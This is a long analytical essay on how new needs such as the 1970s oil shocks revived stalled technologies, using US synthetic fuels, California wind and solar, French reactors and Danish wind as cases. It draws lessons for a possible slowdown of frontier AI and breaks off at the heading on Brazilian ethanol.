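# How new needs revive stalled technologies, from the 1970s oil shocks to the AI slowdown

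## What it means for a new need to revive a stalled technology

A stalled technology is one whose development or use has stopped or slowed well below what was technically possible. The reason may be a law, public opposition, high cost or a lack of funds. Nuclear power and phage therapy, which treats bacterial infections with viruses that kill bacteria, both stalled in many Western countries and later came back, at least in part.

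A stall can end through a resolved objection, when someone answers the original complaint with new evidence that the danger was small or with a cheaper or cleaner design. It can also end through a shock of need, when an outside event or trend sharply raises the value of what the technology can do, even though the complaint still stands. Suppose a family has stopped using its wood stove because it fills the living room with smoke. If a builder relines the chimney and the smoke stops, the objection is resolved and the family can use the stove again. If a January storm cuts the power for a week, the family will light the stove despite the smoke, but they will probably stop using it when the power returns because it still smokes.

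An AI slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It could end in either of two ways. Researchers might show that the dangers are smaller than people fear, or learn to control them. Or a war, an epidemic or an economic slump might make the models seem indispensable, even though the fears are as reasonable as before. Stalled technologies in energy and medicine have been revived this way several times.

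### The balance behind a stall

Let *B* be the benefit that decision-makers expect from a technology, *C* its cost, and *W* the weight they give to the objections. The stall holds while

*B* < *C* + *W*

Resolving an objection lowers *W*, or *C* if the objection was about money. A shock of need instead adds an amount *S* to the left-hand side and leaves the right-hand side unchanged. The technology comes back if *B* + *S* exceeds *C* + *W*. If *S* later shrinks and nothing else has changed, the technology stalls again for the same reasons as before. Nobody computes these sums, but the inequality is useful for asking which term changed.

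British opinion on nuclear power is a fair example of *B* rising while *W* stays the same. According to a review by UKERC, the UK Energy Research Centre, only about a third of people favoured nuclear power unconditionally, but a small majority favoured it when the question stipulated that it would help against climate change. Energy security had a similar effect. *Reframing nuclear power in the UK energy debate* called this attitude "reluctant acceptance", a trade of one risk against another. *Climate change or nuclear power-No thanks!* describes a survey of 1,491 people in autumn 2005, in which very few respondents actively preferred nuclear power to renewable sources when they had the choice. Researchers cited by UKERC warned that a major accident anywhere would change the support dramatically.

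Assuming that a shock changes only *B* is a first approximation. When the American Civil War cut off cotton from the Southern states, British manufacturers had to use poorer Indian cotton. *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2015) showed that this switch induced new technologies. A shock that lasts long enough can therefore change the technology too, and then *C* or *W* may fall.

### Policy, money and output

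A stalled technology can revive at three levels: policy (laws and targets), money (funds and contracts) and output (energy produced, patients treated). Revival at one level may not lead to revival at the next, as when a government repeals a ban but no one places an order, or a company signs a contract for a plant that never runs. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) makes the general point that a policy can be adopted and still fall well short of its intended outcome.

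Green hydrogen, which producers make by splitting water with renewable electricity, is a young technology rather than a stalled one, but it shows how far construction can fall short of announcements. Odenweller and Ueckerdt, in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (2025), followed 190 projects with a planned start in 2023. By 2021, developers had announced 4.3 gigawatts of new capacity for that year. They finished 0.3 gigawatts on time, or 7%. No project announced in 2021 or 2022 without a final investment decision, the step at which the owner commits the money, met the date. Even among those announced in 2022 that had such a decision or were already under construction, only 8% of the capacity was finished on time.

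Over the same three years, the capacity that developers promised for 2030 nearly tripled to 422 gigawatts. Of that, 97% was still at the concept or feasibility stage. Many Europeans had seen the 2022 energy crisis as a chance to speed hydrogen up, but Odenweller and Ueckerdt found no sign of a speed-up in what developers built.

Rising interest rates and the pandemic's effect on supply chains are among the excuses for 2023, but the later figure is worse. Ueckerdt's *Hydrogen project evaluation* puts delivery at 0.5 gigawatts, or 4% of the 12.5 gigawatts announced a year earlier. It also reports that installed capacity had grown by more than 50% a year for five years, so an industry can miss nearly all its targets and still expand fast. Other technologies should not be expected to fail at the same rate. Solar panels and wind turbines, which are highly modular, have no such record, whereas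 carbon capture plants, which are complex and customised, do. Large reactors look more like carbon capture plants in this respect.

### Delivery time

Delivery time runs from the decision to revive a technology until the technology meets the need. If the need is fading during that period, a technology that takes long to deliver may arrive when the crisis is mostly over.

If the extra need halves every *H* years and delivery takes *L* years, the share of the extra need left at delivery is 2^(−*L*/*H*). The figures below are round values chosen to illustrate the formula, not findings about any real case.

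| Illustrative case | Delivery time *L* (years) | Halving time *H* (years) | Extra need left at delivery | Starting shock required, as a multiple of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 0.9 | 1.5 | about 66% | 1.5 |
| Restart of a closed reactor | 4 | 3 | about 40% | 2.5 |
| New reactor | 10 | 3 | about 10% | 10 |

The last column follows from the inequality. The gap, *C* + *W* − *B*, is the amount by which the technology falls short in ordinary times. For the technology to still be worth having when it arrives, the shock must start at 2^(*L*/*H*) times the gap. A vaccine needs a shock 1.5 times the gap. A new reactor needs one ten times the gap, unless there is a reason to build it that is unrelated to the shock.

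Real needs do not decay so neatly. Some grow, as demand for electricity can for decades, and the formula does not apply to them. Shocks also recur, so a plant that a government orders in one crisis may open in the next. And nobody knows *H* at the time of the decision, when the need is most vivid and people are likely to overestimate how long it will last.

### Policy windows

Attention also fades, often faster than the need. The political scientist John Kingdon built a theory of policymaking on this in 1984. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) summarises the theory as three separate streams: problems that catch policymakers' attention, solutions that specialists develop, and politics, meaning the motive and opportunity to act. Major change requires all three to meet during a short "window of opportunity", and most of these windows close before anyone uses them.

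Attention shifts from one problem to the next faster than people can develop good solutions, so advocates prepare solutions in advance and wait for a suitable problem. A stalled technology is well suited to this because it already exists in some form and often has supporters who never gave up. It may even help create the window, because attention to a problem may last only where policymakers know that a solution is available, as Cairney and Zahariadis note.

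But a crisis does not guarantee a window. Signé cites Thomas Birkland's finding that the effect of a dramatic event depends on the field it affects, including whether organised groups are ready to use the event. Later theorists also distinguish the window in which a proposal reaches the agenda from the one in which it becomes policy, when vetoes and the balance of party votes matter. A technology can therefore reach the agenda and still fail to win policy support.

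### How a revival can outlast its shock

The simplest way for a revival to last is for the need to persist, so that *S* never fades.

A revival can also outlast the emergency that prompted it if the technology's cost, *C*, falls far enough in the meantime for people to keep buying it. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) explains that cost tends to fall as a power of the total quantity ever made, so each doubling of that total lowers cost by a constant fraction. A stall interrupts this decline, and a revival restarts it.

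The best-measured example is French cotton spinning during Napoleon's blockade of British goods. In 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies and Britain about 18,000. When the blockade began in 1806, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London. British goods still got through, but by long detours that made British yarn much harder to get in northern France than in the south. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Juhász (2018) found that mechanised cotton spinning expanded more in the better-protected regions, and that their advantage persisted after the wars. In the earlier version of the paper, Juhász (2015) estimated that each additional spindle in 1812 due to the blockade led to about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. The evidence is consistent with spinners having learned by doing.

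The shock lasted less than a decade, but its effects lasted most of a century. France and Britain also imposed tariffs on each other's cotton goods after the wars, so low prices may not fully explain the lasting effects. Juhász therefore checked exports, which rose substantially. Smith (2018) reports in *Testing the infant-industry argument* that Juhász also doubts the result applies to countries already at the technological frontier.

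The remaining way for a revived technology to last, as the tariffs suggest, is for laws, contracts and interest groups to keep it in place. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) argues that legislatures find it easier to enact a rule than to repeal one, since the coalition that won the original vote usually survives and now has the advantage of defending the status quo. That argument is about bans, but it applies equally to a subsidy or a twenty-year purchase contract once people earn their living from it. It also means that a restriction may survive a sudden new need large enough to justify lifting it.

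### When a need can take the credit

A revival that follows a crisis need not be the crisis's doing. Four tests help.

Timing is the first test because it is the easiest to fail. According to the Hungarian research institute Századvég, the share of people in the European Union who opposed nuclear energy fell from 45% in 2016 to 15% in 2026, while support rose from 17% to 37%. This trend began before Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the energy crisis, so they did not start it. *Ambivalence on Nuclear Energy* shows that support in France was already rising before the invasion and owed much to the elections of 2021 and 2022.

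Another test is to compare places the shock hit hard with places it reached less or not at all. This comparison makes the French cotton study convincing. Juhász compared the change in spinning capacity in regions where trade with Britain became much more expensive with the change in regions where it did not, and ran placebo tests to rule out other causes. National energy policy rarely allows such a clean comparison, but comparing two countries with similar reactors and different fuel supplies can still be informative.

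Decision-makers' stated reasons are weak evidence on their own. As Kingdon described, advocates may spend years waiting for a problem to which they can attach their solution, so a minister who cites a crisis may be giving the cause of a decision or a pretext for it. Documents from before the crisis help distinguish the two.

The last test is whether the objections to the technology had changed. If a safer design or a reassuring trial appeared in the same years as the shock, the new need explains only part of the revival, and the revival is more likely to last than if the need were its only cause.

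### What the existing case collections offer

Two research efforts have collected cases of technologies that people held back despite strong reasons to go ahead. One is the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which AI Impacts, a research group that studies how societies handle powerful new technologies, set up to learn when concern about harm to others can overcome a large incentive. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued* (2023), contains three cases that the project investigated: geoengineering (deliberate cooling of the climate), nuclear power, and challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. The project estimates the value forgone at billions of dollars a year for nuclear power and trillions for the other two.

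According to AI Impacts, such sums did not win in large part because of social norms backed by enforceable rules. Regulators take the blame when they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well, so *W* weighs more in their decisions than *B* does. Scientists have great influence early on. A stall can also sustain itself. Opponents of geoengineering object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they have blocked the experiments that could provide the evidence, so the objection is hard to resolve from within the debate.

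AI Impacts also says the biggest doubt about its conclusion is whether decision-makers had much temptation to resist. The benefits of nuclear power or an earlier vaccine are spread over the public, and it is unclear how much of them any company or official could have captured.

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas lists delayed and abandoned technologies, from weather weapons to an early Soviet internet. He points out that states gave up most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Mechanised sawmills went unbuilt in England for centuries because people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. The causes Maas found include cost, infighting, diplomatic haggling and, in a few cases, real concern about risk. He argues that historians undercount restraint because an unbuilt machine leaves few traces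 and later observers assume it would never have worked. He is not especially hopeful about restraint in AI, which lacks some features that helped in earlier cases, such as a long wait before any profitable use.

Both collections provide little evidence on reversals. AI Impacts chose its cases because people had resisted the technology, and it dates all three as continuing to the present, so none has an ending to study. The rest of its list consists of plausible cases it had not investigated. Maas counted about 160 candidates in his longer list and said many needed much more work.

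In a separate study, AI Impacts examined overhang, the idea that progress held back by a ban would rush forward once the ban ended. Among several hundred graphs of technological progress, it found one case of faster growth after an outside interruption, in the land speed record after the Second World War. It also found that governments seldom lift a ban completely. Its example is the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, which join genetic material from different organisms. The moratorium began in 1974, and scientists replaced it with strict safety guidelines after a conference the following year. They had found a way to manage the objection to the experiments, and no outside emergency had forced them to act.

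## 1973 to 1986: American energy programmes that the oil shocks started and cheap oil ended

In October 1973 Arab producers cut off oil to the United States, and in 1974 American refiners paid three times as much for imported crude as they had the year before. The Iranian revolution of 1979 set off a second jump in prices, which peaked in 1981, slid for four years and collapsed in 1986. While prices were rising, the American government backed fuel from coal and shale, subsidised wind and solar power and roughly tripled its spending on energy research. It closed or cut nearly all of these programmes as prices fell.

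### The price of oil

The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Crude Oil Refiner Acquisition Costs, 1968-2011* (2012) gives the average price that refiners paid for a barrel of imported oil.

| Year | Dollars of the time | 2005 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 4.08 | 14.50 |
| 1974 | 12.52 | 40.80 |
| 1978 | 14.57 | 36.03 |
| 1981 | 37.05 | 70.88 |
| 1985 | 26.99 | 43.80 |
| 1986 | 14.00 | 22.23 |

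Monthly prices reached higher and lower extremes than the annual averages show. In the monthly series *U.S. Crude Oil Imported Acquisition Cost by Refiners*, the price peaked at $39.00 in February 1981 and fell to a low of $10.91 in July 1986. It averaged about $12 from June to September 1986.

Oil in 1986 was still about 50% more expensive in real terms than in 1973, but the increase over the 1973 price had shrunk by 86% in five years, equivalent to halving every 1.7 years. The decline was uneven, with about half of the increase remaining in 1985 and most of that disappearing within a few months.

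### Fuel from coal and oil shale

Coal contains much less hydrogen than oil or natural gas does, so turning it into either is largely a matter of adding hydrogen. In gasification, operators react crushed coal with steam and oxygen at high temperature, which yields carbon monoxide and hydrogen. They remove the sulphur, convert some of the carbon monoxide into more hydrogen with extra steam, and pass the mixture over a catalyst to make methane, the main component of natural gas:

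CO + 3H₂ → CH₄ + H₂O

A different catalyst gives liquid fuels. Another route skips the gas and forces hydrogen into the coal directly under great pressure.

Oil shale is a rock that contains kerogen, a solid organic material, rather than liquid oil. A company mines and crushes the rock, then heats it to about 500°C in a vessel called a retort. The kerogen breaks down into vapour, which condenses into a heavy oil that needs treatment with hydrogen before a refinery can use it. Most of the rock remains as waste.

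The American government had tried to produce fuel from both shale and coal long before 1973. According to the University of Colorado's *Engineering a Boom*, a history of the Colorado shale country, Congress authorised demonstration plants in 1944 because of wartime shortages, and the Bureau of Mines tested mining and retorting methods at Anvil Points. Congress ended the funding in 1956. When the Interior Department offered three shale tracts for lease in 1968, the large oil companies showed little interest. *Why It Is Difficult to Implement Industrial Policies* describes the federal coal pilot-plant programme of 1959 to 1968 as "feeble". Both technologies stalled because foreign crude was plentiful and much cheaper.

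The oil embargo briefly revived interest in oil shale. In 1974 the winning bid for a lease on a Colorado tract was more than $210 million. By 1976 the panic had passed, companies were asking to suspend their leases, and the industry's magazine had closed.

### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

The second shock produced a much larger effort. According to a White House fact sheet, President Carter wanted a public corporation whose goal would be 2.5 million barrels a day of oil substitutes by 1990. The House had approved $3 billion for purchase commitments and price guarantees. By the time the Senate had finished, the programme had grown to $88 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation* (1985). Breetz (2012), in *Fueled by Crisis*, counts it among three American "crash programs" for alternative fuels that followed energy shocks.

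The U.S. Congress' *Energy Security Act* (1980), which Carter signed on 30 June, set national production goals for synthetic fuel of at least the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. The new Synthetic Fuels Corporation could at first commit $20 billion, minus up to $5.2 billion that other federal agencies might use. It could ask for up to $68 billion more once Congress had approved a long-term strategy.

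Congress wanted private firms to build the plants, with the Corporation carrying part of the risk. The Corporation could guarantee loans for up to 75% of a plant's initial estimated cost, or guarantee a minimum price for the fuel. It could also agree to buy the output, lend money directly or take a share in a small first plant. As a last resort, it could own up to three plants itself.

A price guarantee costs the government nothing when oil is expensive and most when oil is cheap, which is when the country least needs the alternative fuel. The Department of Energy guaranteed the Union Oil Company $42.50 a barrel for 10,000 barrels a day from its Colorado shale plant. At the July 1986 oil price, the government would have owed $31.59 a barrel, or about $115 million a year, if shale oil sold for the same price as imported crude and the guaranteed price had not risen with inflation. At that rate,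 the guarantee would have reached its $400 million ceiling in three and a half years. However, the plant had technical trouble and could not perform as planned.

Carter also proposed an Energy Mobilization Board that could bypass state and local permits and national environmental rules. The oil shock had made shale more valuable, but its opponents still objected. Many people in western Colorado feared that their region would become a "national sacrifice zone". Western governors supported them, and Congress rejected the board.

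Progress was slow from the start. The Corporation's board had no quorum until October 1981. None of the proposals from its first round survived past December 1982, as Hans Landsberg and Michael Coda reported for Resources for the Future (1983), a Washington research institute. By February 1983 the Congressional Research Service (1983) thought that even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987, or 6% to 12% of the goal, would be a major achievement.

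### Colony and the arithmetic of a forecast

Exxon had meanwhile made the largest commitment to shale. In May 1980 it paid $400 million to join the Colony project, near the small town of Parachute. It also published a plan for the industry to produce 8 million barrels a day by 2010, from up to six open-pit mines that would be among the world's largest. Parachute grew from 300 people to 1,200 in three years.

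On 2 May 1982 Exxon withdrew from the Colony oil shale project, and the 2,100 people working on it lost their jobs overnight. The day is still known locally as Black Sunday. Other companies followed. Nearly 24,000 people left two Colorado counties between 1983 and 1985, and foreclosures in one of them rose from 98 in 1980 to more than 1,600 in 1985.

Imported oil that month still cost $32.78 a barrel, only 16% below its peak, although the University of Colorado history blames falling oil prices. Construction costs had changed far more. Landsberg and Coda note that the estimate for Colony had more than doubled from $3.5 billion, to a level that implied oil at about $100 a barrel. Colony would have lost money even at the highest price of the crisis. It made sense only if oil kept rising for years, and by 1982 few people in the industry still expected that.

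An example shows how much depended on the oil price forecast. A plant that makes 50,000 barrels a day for 330 days a year produces 16.5 million barrels annually. The example assumes a cost of $92 a barrel, the figure the Heritage Foundation used in 1985. The foundation said that forecasters in the Carter years had expected oil to sell for about $115 a barrel in 1990, whereas many analysts in 1985 expected less than $50. The last row below uses the actual 1990 price of imported oil.

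| Oil price in 1990 | Gain or loss per barrel | Gain or loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| $115 (forecast around 1980) | +$23 | +$380 million |
| $50 (upper end of the 1985 forecast) | −$42 | −$693 million |
| $21.76 (actual) | −$70.24 | −$1,159 million |

### Great Plains and Cool Water

Great Plains in North Dakota was the first commercial-scale American plant to make natural gas from coal. It could produce the equivalent of about 23,000 barrels of oil a day. GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1985), a report by Congress's auditors, says the builders finished the plant on schedule in December 1984 and within the cost estimate, although the sulphur removal unit did not yet meet the state's pollution limits.

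When the Department of Energy guaranteed the plant's loan in January 1982, the owners projected a pre-tax profit of $2.2 billion through 1996. By September 1983 the projection for the same years was a loss of $1.2 billion, mainly because the Department had lowered its forecasts of energy prices. The plant was still expected to earn $8.6 billion over its whole life to 2009, but the owners would first have had to put in another $1.3 billion to keep it solvent. They asked for help, and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation agreed in principle to provide up to $720 million in price guarantees if the Department eased the terms of the loan. The Department refused, and on 1 August 1985 the owners defaulted on a debt of $1.54 billion.

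Great Plains shows that a short delivery time is not enough for a plant with a large debt, because the need has to last until the loan is paid off. The plant was ready while about 60% of the oil price increase remained, which is quick for its size, but its owners needed high prices for another decade or more to repay the loan.

After the default, the operator kept the plant running for the Department. In 1986 the pipeline companies were paying between $3.37 and $5.71 per million British thermal units for the gas, according to GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1986). The original contract had set a base price of $6.75 in 1980 dollars. In 1988 the government sold the plant to a neighbouring electricity cooperative for a small fraction of what it had cost, so gas sales no longer had to repay most of the construction cost. The cooperative was still running the plant decades later.

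The Corporation's own success, the Cool Water plant in the Californian desert, was smaller. It turned coal into gas and burned the gas to generate about 100 megawatts of electricity. The plant started up in spring 1984 with a $120 million price guarantee, and Hans Landsberg of Resources for the Future judged that it was working well and cleanly. It ran until 1989.

### Abolition

Congress lost patience with the Corporation before oil became cheap. It cut the Corporation's spending authority by nearly half in 1984, and *Time* reported that the House voted 312 to 111 in the summer of 1985 to end its funding. President Reagan signed the bill abolishing it in December 1985, when imported oil still cost $26 a barrel. The Corporation closed in April 1986, when oil cost $13. Falling prices had already driven away most of the private sponsors, but the price collapse of 1986 came too late to have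 caused the decision to abolish the Corporation.

The growing federal deficit, Reagan's dislike of government involvement in markets and the departures of the Corporation's first two presidents also counted against it. The first resigned in 1983 over accusations that he had charged the Corporation $25,000 in mortgage payments, and the second left a year later after news of an investigation into a bank he had headed.

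The money involved was far less than the sums in the law. Landsberg lists two price guarantees made by the Corporation itself, the one for Cool Water and another of $620 million for a coal gasification plant in Louisiana. Together they come to less than 1% of the $88 billion in the law, and they were the most the Corporation might pay. The Department of Energy bore the largest loss, at Great Plains.

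### Wind and solar power in California

California's revival produced more output. A 1978 federal law required utilities to buy electricity from small independent producers at what it would have cost them to get the same power elsewhere. In 1983 the state's regulators offered a standard contract that could run for up to thirty years and fix the energy price for the first ten, based on forecasts that oil and gas would be expensive. Investors could also recover 25% of the cost of a wind turbine through federal tax credits, and up to 25% more through a state credit.

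California had almost no wind power in 1981 and more than 1,000 megawatts by the end of 1985. The credits rewarded investors for buying turbines rather than generating electricity, so many early machines were poor and soon broke down. Regulators withdrew the contract in 1985, the federal energy credit for wind expired at the end of that year, and the state credit expired later. New construction then fell sharply.

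Solar thermal power lasted a little longer. Luz International built nine plants in the Mojave Desert between 1984 and 1990, with a total capacity of 354 megawatts. In these plants, curved mirrors heat oil in a pipe, and the hot oil raises steam for a turbine. Luz went bankrupt in 1991, after years of cheap gas and inconsistent tax support.

The plants it had built kept running, most of them for about thirty years. Their contracts gave them the steady income that high oil prices had failed to give Great Plains, because the utilities had to pay the agreed price even after the forecast behind it proved wrong. The utilities' customers paid the extra cost.

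### Research money

Research spending rose and fell with the price of oil. Daniel Kammen and Gregory Nemet's *Reversing the Incredible Shrinking Energy R&D Budget* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2005) puts federal energy research at $7.8 billion, in 2002 dollars, in its peak year between 1975 and 1982. Its scenarios for the future start from about $3.4 billion in 2005, less than half as much. Over roughly the same period, energy's share of all American research and development, public and private, fell from 10% to 2%.

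Companies did not make up the difference. In the early 1980s energy firms spent more on research than drug firms did, but by 2005 drug firms were spending ten times as much.

### Prices and patents

Expensive oil also gives inventors a reason to look for substitutes, even without a government programme. Economists use the term "induced innovation" when people respond to a higher price by inventing ways to use less of something. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, tested the idea on American patents from 1970 to 1994.

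In an earlier draft of the paper, Popp (1999) explains that he took the patents that private American inventors applied for in each energy technology and divided them by all such patents in the same year. A plain count of energy patents would mislead, because inventors' tendency to patent changed in every field over those years. He then related the logarithm of that share to the logarithm of energy prices, with federal research spending among the controls.

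He also needed to know how much useful knowledge inventors had to build on. Patents cite earlier ones, so he used the citations to estimate how useful each year's patents had been to later inventors. In most of the technologies, patenting peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices rose until 1981. A likely reason is that inventors had used up the easier ideas. An estimate that ignores this understates the effect of prices.

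*Promoting Clean Energy Innovation* (Popp, 2019) summarises a published estimate that a 10% rise in energy prices leads in the long run to 3.5% more patents in 11 alternative-energy and energy-saving technologies, with a mean lag of 3.71 years. On this estimate, a doubling of prices would raise patenting by about 27%. If prices then fell back, patenting would return to its earlier rate, although the inventions already made would remain. Ley, Stucki and Woerter later found a similar figure, 3.4%, for green innovations across 18 OECD countries.

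Nuclear power may be an exception. In *The Determinants of Invention in Electricity Generation Technologies*, an OECD working paper, Lanzi, Haščič and Johnstone (2012) studied patents in 11 countries from 1978 to 2008. They counted only inventions with patent applications in more than one country, a rough filter for value. Renewable energy patents rose with the price of oil. Patents for cleaner and more efficient fossil-fuel plants rose with it at first, then fell as the price climbed further. The estimated effect of the oil price on nuclear patents was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas public research funding was associated with more nuclear patents.

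The study has only 123 observations, none from before 1978, so it could have missed a modest effect or a burst of invention after the first oil shock. Still, it gives little reason to expect expensive fuel alone to produce better reactors. If expensive fuel alone does not improve reactors, a fuel crisis can make people want nuclear power again while leaving the objections to it largely unchanged.

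### Was it a mistake to close the programmes?

Later oil prices support the decision to close the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. Between 1986 and 2003 the annual average price of imported oil never rose above about $31 a barrel in 2005 dollars, less than half the 1981 average. If industry had met the 1992 target of 2 million barrels a day at $92 a barrel, the fuel would have cost some $54 billion more that year than the same amount of imported oil. This figure leaves out the fuel's value as insurance and any effect of the extra supply on the world oil price, but those benefits would have had to be very large to close the gap. As early as 1983, Landsberg and Coda wrote that the Corporation's delays "may have been fortunate", since a faster start would have left the government with more half-built plants to rescue.

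The worse mistake was the production target. Meeting the 1987 goal would have taken ten plants of 50,000 barrels a day, at $3.5 to $4.5 billion each, using technology that nobody had tested at that scale. Some people had argued in 1980 for a smaller programme of "information and insurance", with plants just large enough to learn what the fuel would cost and what might go wrong. Their opponents replied that this would not impress OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters.

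By 1985 both Landsberg and the more free-market Heritage Foundation thought that the government should have concentrated on learning how to make the fuel. Landsberg also warned that abolishing the Corporation "could prove unwise", because oil would one day become expensive again. Oil did become expensive again, though the annual average price of imported oil did not pass its 1981 level in real terms until 2008.

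The cuts in research are harder to defend. A plant loses money on every barrel when oil is cheap, but research costs far less and has to start long before anyone needs the result. Popp reports that publicly funded research can take more than a decade to get from a scientific article to a patent, so a government that funds research only while oil is expensive will often stop too soon. His evidence that inventors were running out of easy ideas by the late 1970s would justify some reduction, but hardly two decades of decline.

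French nuclear power, Danish wind, Brazilian ethanol and Japanese solar research all survived the same fall in oil prices, so cheap oil did not make such a complete American retreat inevitable.

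## 1973 to 2003: energy programmes that outlasted cheap oil

Two of these four foreign programmes, Danish wind and Brazilian ethanol, nearly collapsed. Vestas, the Danish turbine maker, stopped paying its creditors in October 1986. Vehicles that ran only on ethanol fell from 92% of new Brazilian registrations in 1985 to 2.5% in 1995.

### French reactors

In 1973 France got 70% of its energy from imported oil, according to Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité*, and lacked the coal that Britain and West Germany had. In 1974 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer committed the state electricity company, EDF, to ordering about 13 gigawatts of reactors within two years. France had about 3 gigawatts at the time, including experimental reactors.

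Grubler (2009) explains in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* that the engineers who ran French energy had wanted a large nuclear programme before the embargo. They had settled their main technical dispute in 1970, when they dropped a French gas-cooled design for an American pressurised-water design. EDF ordered six of the American-designed reactors between 1970 and 1973. The oil shock therefore explains the scale and urgency of the Messmer plan better than it explains the choice of nuclear power.

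EDF ordered reactors in large series, each built to the same design. Its head, Marcel Boiteux, recalled that the company saved engineers' improvements for the next series and changed nothing in the current one. Grubler gives these figures for the six series.

| Series | Reactors | Size (megawatts) | Built between | Mean construction time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 1971–1979 | 63 |
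| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 1974–1985 | 65 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 1976–1987 | 67 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 1977–1986 | 78 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 1979–1993 | 90 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,500 | 1984–1999 | 126 |

Nuclear power supplied about 8% of French electricity in 1973 and about 75% in 1990. But the reactors became more expensive. Grubler found that the real cost per kilowatt more than tripled between the first series and the last. EDF had expected larger reactors to be cheaper, but they took longer to build and each redesign brought new faults. Later figures from the French Court of Auditors suggest that costs rose less than this, and that building the same model repeatedly lowered them somewhat.

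Objections to nuclear power persisted. According to the Paris School of Economics' *How did France revolutionise its energy mix in the 1970s?*, EDF's calculations left out the risk of an accident and the management of radioactive waste. Protests grew between 1975 and 1977, then faded after some turned violent and it became clear that they would not change the policy. François Mitterrand campaigned for president in 1981 promising to halt new orders and hold a referendum. After he won, parliament debated the matter for two days and the programme continued.

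Slow growth in demand did more to restrain France's nuclear programme. In 1973 the official planning commission expected the country to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430. EDF had borrowed heavily with the state's backing, mostly on American markets. Its debt passed 100 billion francs around 1980 and reached about 230 billion by the end of the decade. The government cut reactor orders from nine to six in 1982–83 and then to about two a year. After 1986 EDF ordered only two more.

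By then it was too late to undo most of the programme. Builders finished the first four series, 42 of the eventual 58 reactors, by 1987. To see why that mattered, split the cost *C* into construction, *K*, and running costs, *R*. A new reactor is worth starting only if

*B* + *S* > *K* + *R* + *W*

Once it is finished, EDF has to repay the lenders whether or not it runs, so it is worth keeping as long as

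*B* > *R* + *W*

Suppose, using invented figures, that building a reactor costs 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it costs 1.5 cents and *W* is zero. The reactor is worth building only if its electricity is worth more than 4.5 cents, but once it is finished, the owner should keep it running at any price above 1.5 cents. Oil could therefore become very cheap without giving the owner of a French reactor a good reason to close it.

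To use the surplus, EDF exported about 77 terawatt-hours a year, a fifth of its nuclear output, and promoted electric heating, which went into two-thirds of new homes. The reactors did less to end France's dependence on oil, because most cars and lorries still needed it. In 2007 France used more oil per person than Italy, which had no nuclear plants.

### Danish wind turbines

Danish power companies also wanted reactors. In 1973 imported oil provided more than 90% of the country's energy, and by 1974 planners had identified 16 possible nuclear sites. An opposition movement campaigned until March 1985, when parliament excluded nuclear power from energy planning. *30 Years of Policies for Wind Energy*, a history by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) and the wind industry's trade body (GWEC), says that independent experts had published two alternative energy plans in the meantime,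 both with a large role for wind. Opposition to nuclear power therefore gave people a reason to support wind besides the price of oil.

After the oil crisis, Danish builders returned to a simple, robust design that Johannes Juul had worked out in the 1950s and used it to make small wind turbines. Vestas, then a maker of cranes and farm machinery, sold its first turbine in 1979, with a capacity of 30 kilowatts. The next year a storm snapped a blade at its factory. The company stopped production, spent a year finding the flaw and then began making its own blades. It could afford to learn this way because each turbine, unlike a nuclear reactor, was cheap.

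At first the state paid up to 30% of the cost of installing a turbine. It lowered the grant in steps and abolished it in 1988, but utilities still had to connect turbines to the grid and buy their power at a fair price. Since a turbine cost too much for most households, neighbours formed cooperatives and bought one together.

Most of the early growth came from California, where tax credits had created a boom. According to Vestas' *From 1971-1986*, the American developer Zond ordered 155 turbines from Vestas in 1981 and 550 in 1982, and Vestas grew from 200 employees to 870. Wind Works' *European Experience* reports that European makers, most of them Danish, shipped more than 2,000 turbines to the United States in 1985. That year Zond ordered another 1,200 from Vestas for delivery by 1 December. The shipping company went bankrupt and the turbines arrived late. Zond refused them and could not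 pay for those it already had. In 1986 the Danish government halved its own tax rebate for turbines, and Vestas suspended payments on 3 October.

Most of the harm in this crisis came from the missed deadline and the end of the American tax credits. Both happened before the oil price collapsed, so cheap oil was not the main cause.

The home market kept the Danish industry going. In 1985 the utilities had agreed with the government to build 100 megawatts of wind power between 1986 and 1990. Vestas reopened as a smaller company with 60 staff, and Danish foreign aid paid for six of its early projects in India. By 1990 Vestas was selling 342 turbines to a single Californian wind farm.

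Climate change then gave the Danish government a further reason to support wind power. Its 1990 energy plan aimed to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% between 1988 and 2005 and to get 10% of electricity from wind. From 1993 a fixed tariff and tax refunds made wind power a safe investment. Capacity rose from 500 megawatts that year to 3,115 in 2003, when wind met 16% of electricity demand. By 2001 cooperatives with more than 100,000 member families had installed 86% of the country's turbines.

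The industry still depended on the tariff rules. The government replaced the tariff with less generous terms in the early 2000s, and total capacity grew by only 43 megawatts from 2003 to 2008.

### Brazilian ethanol

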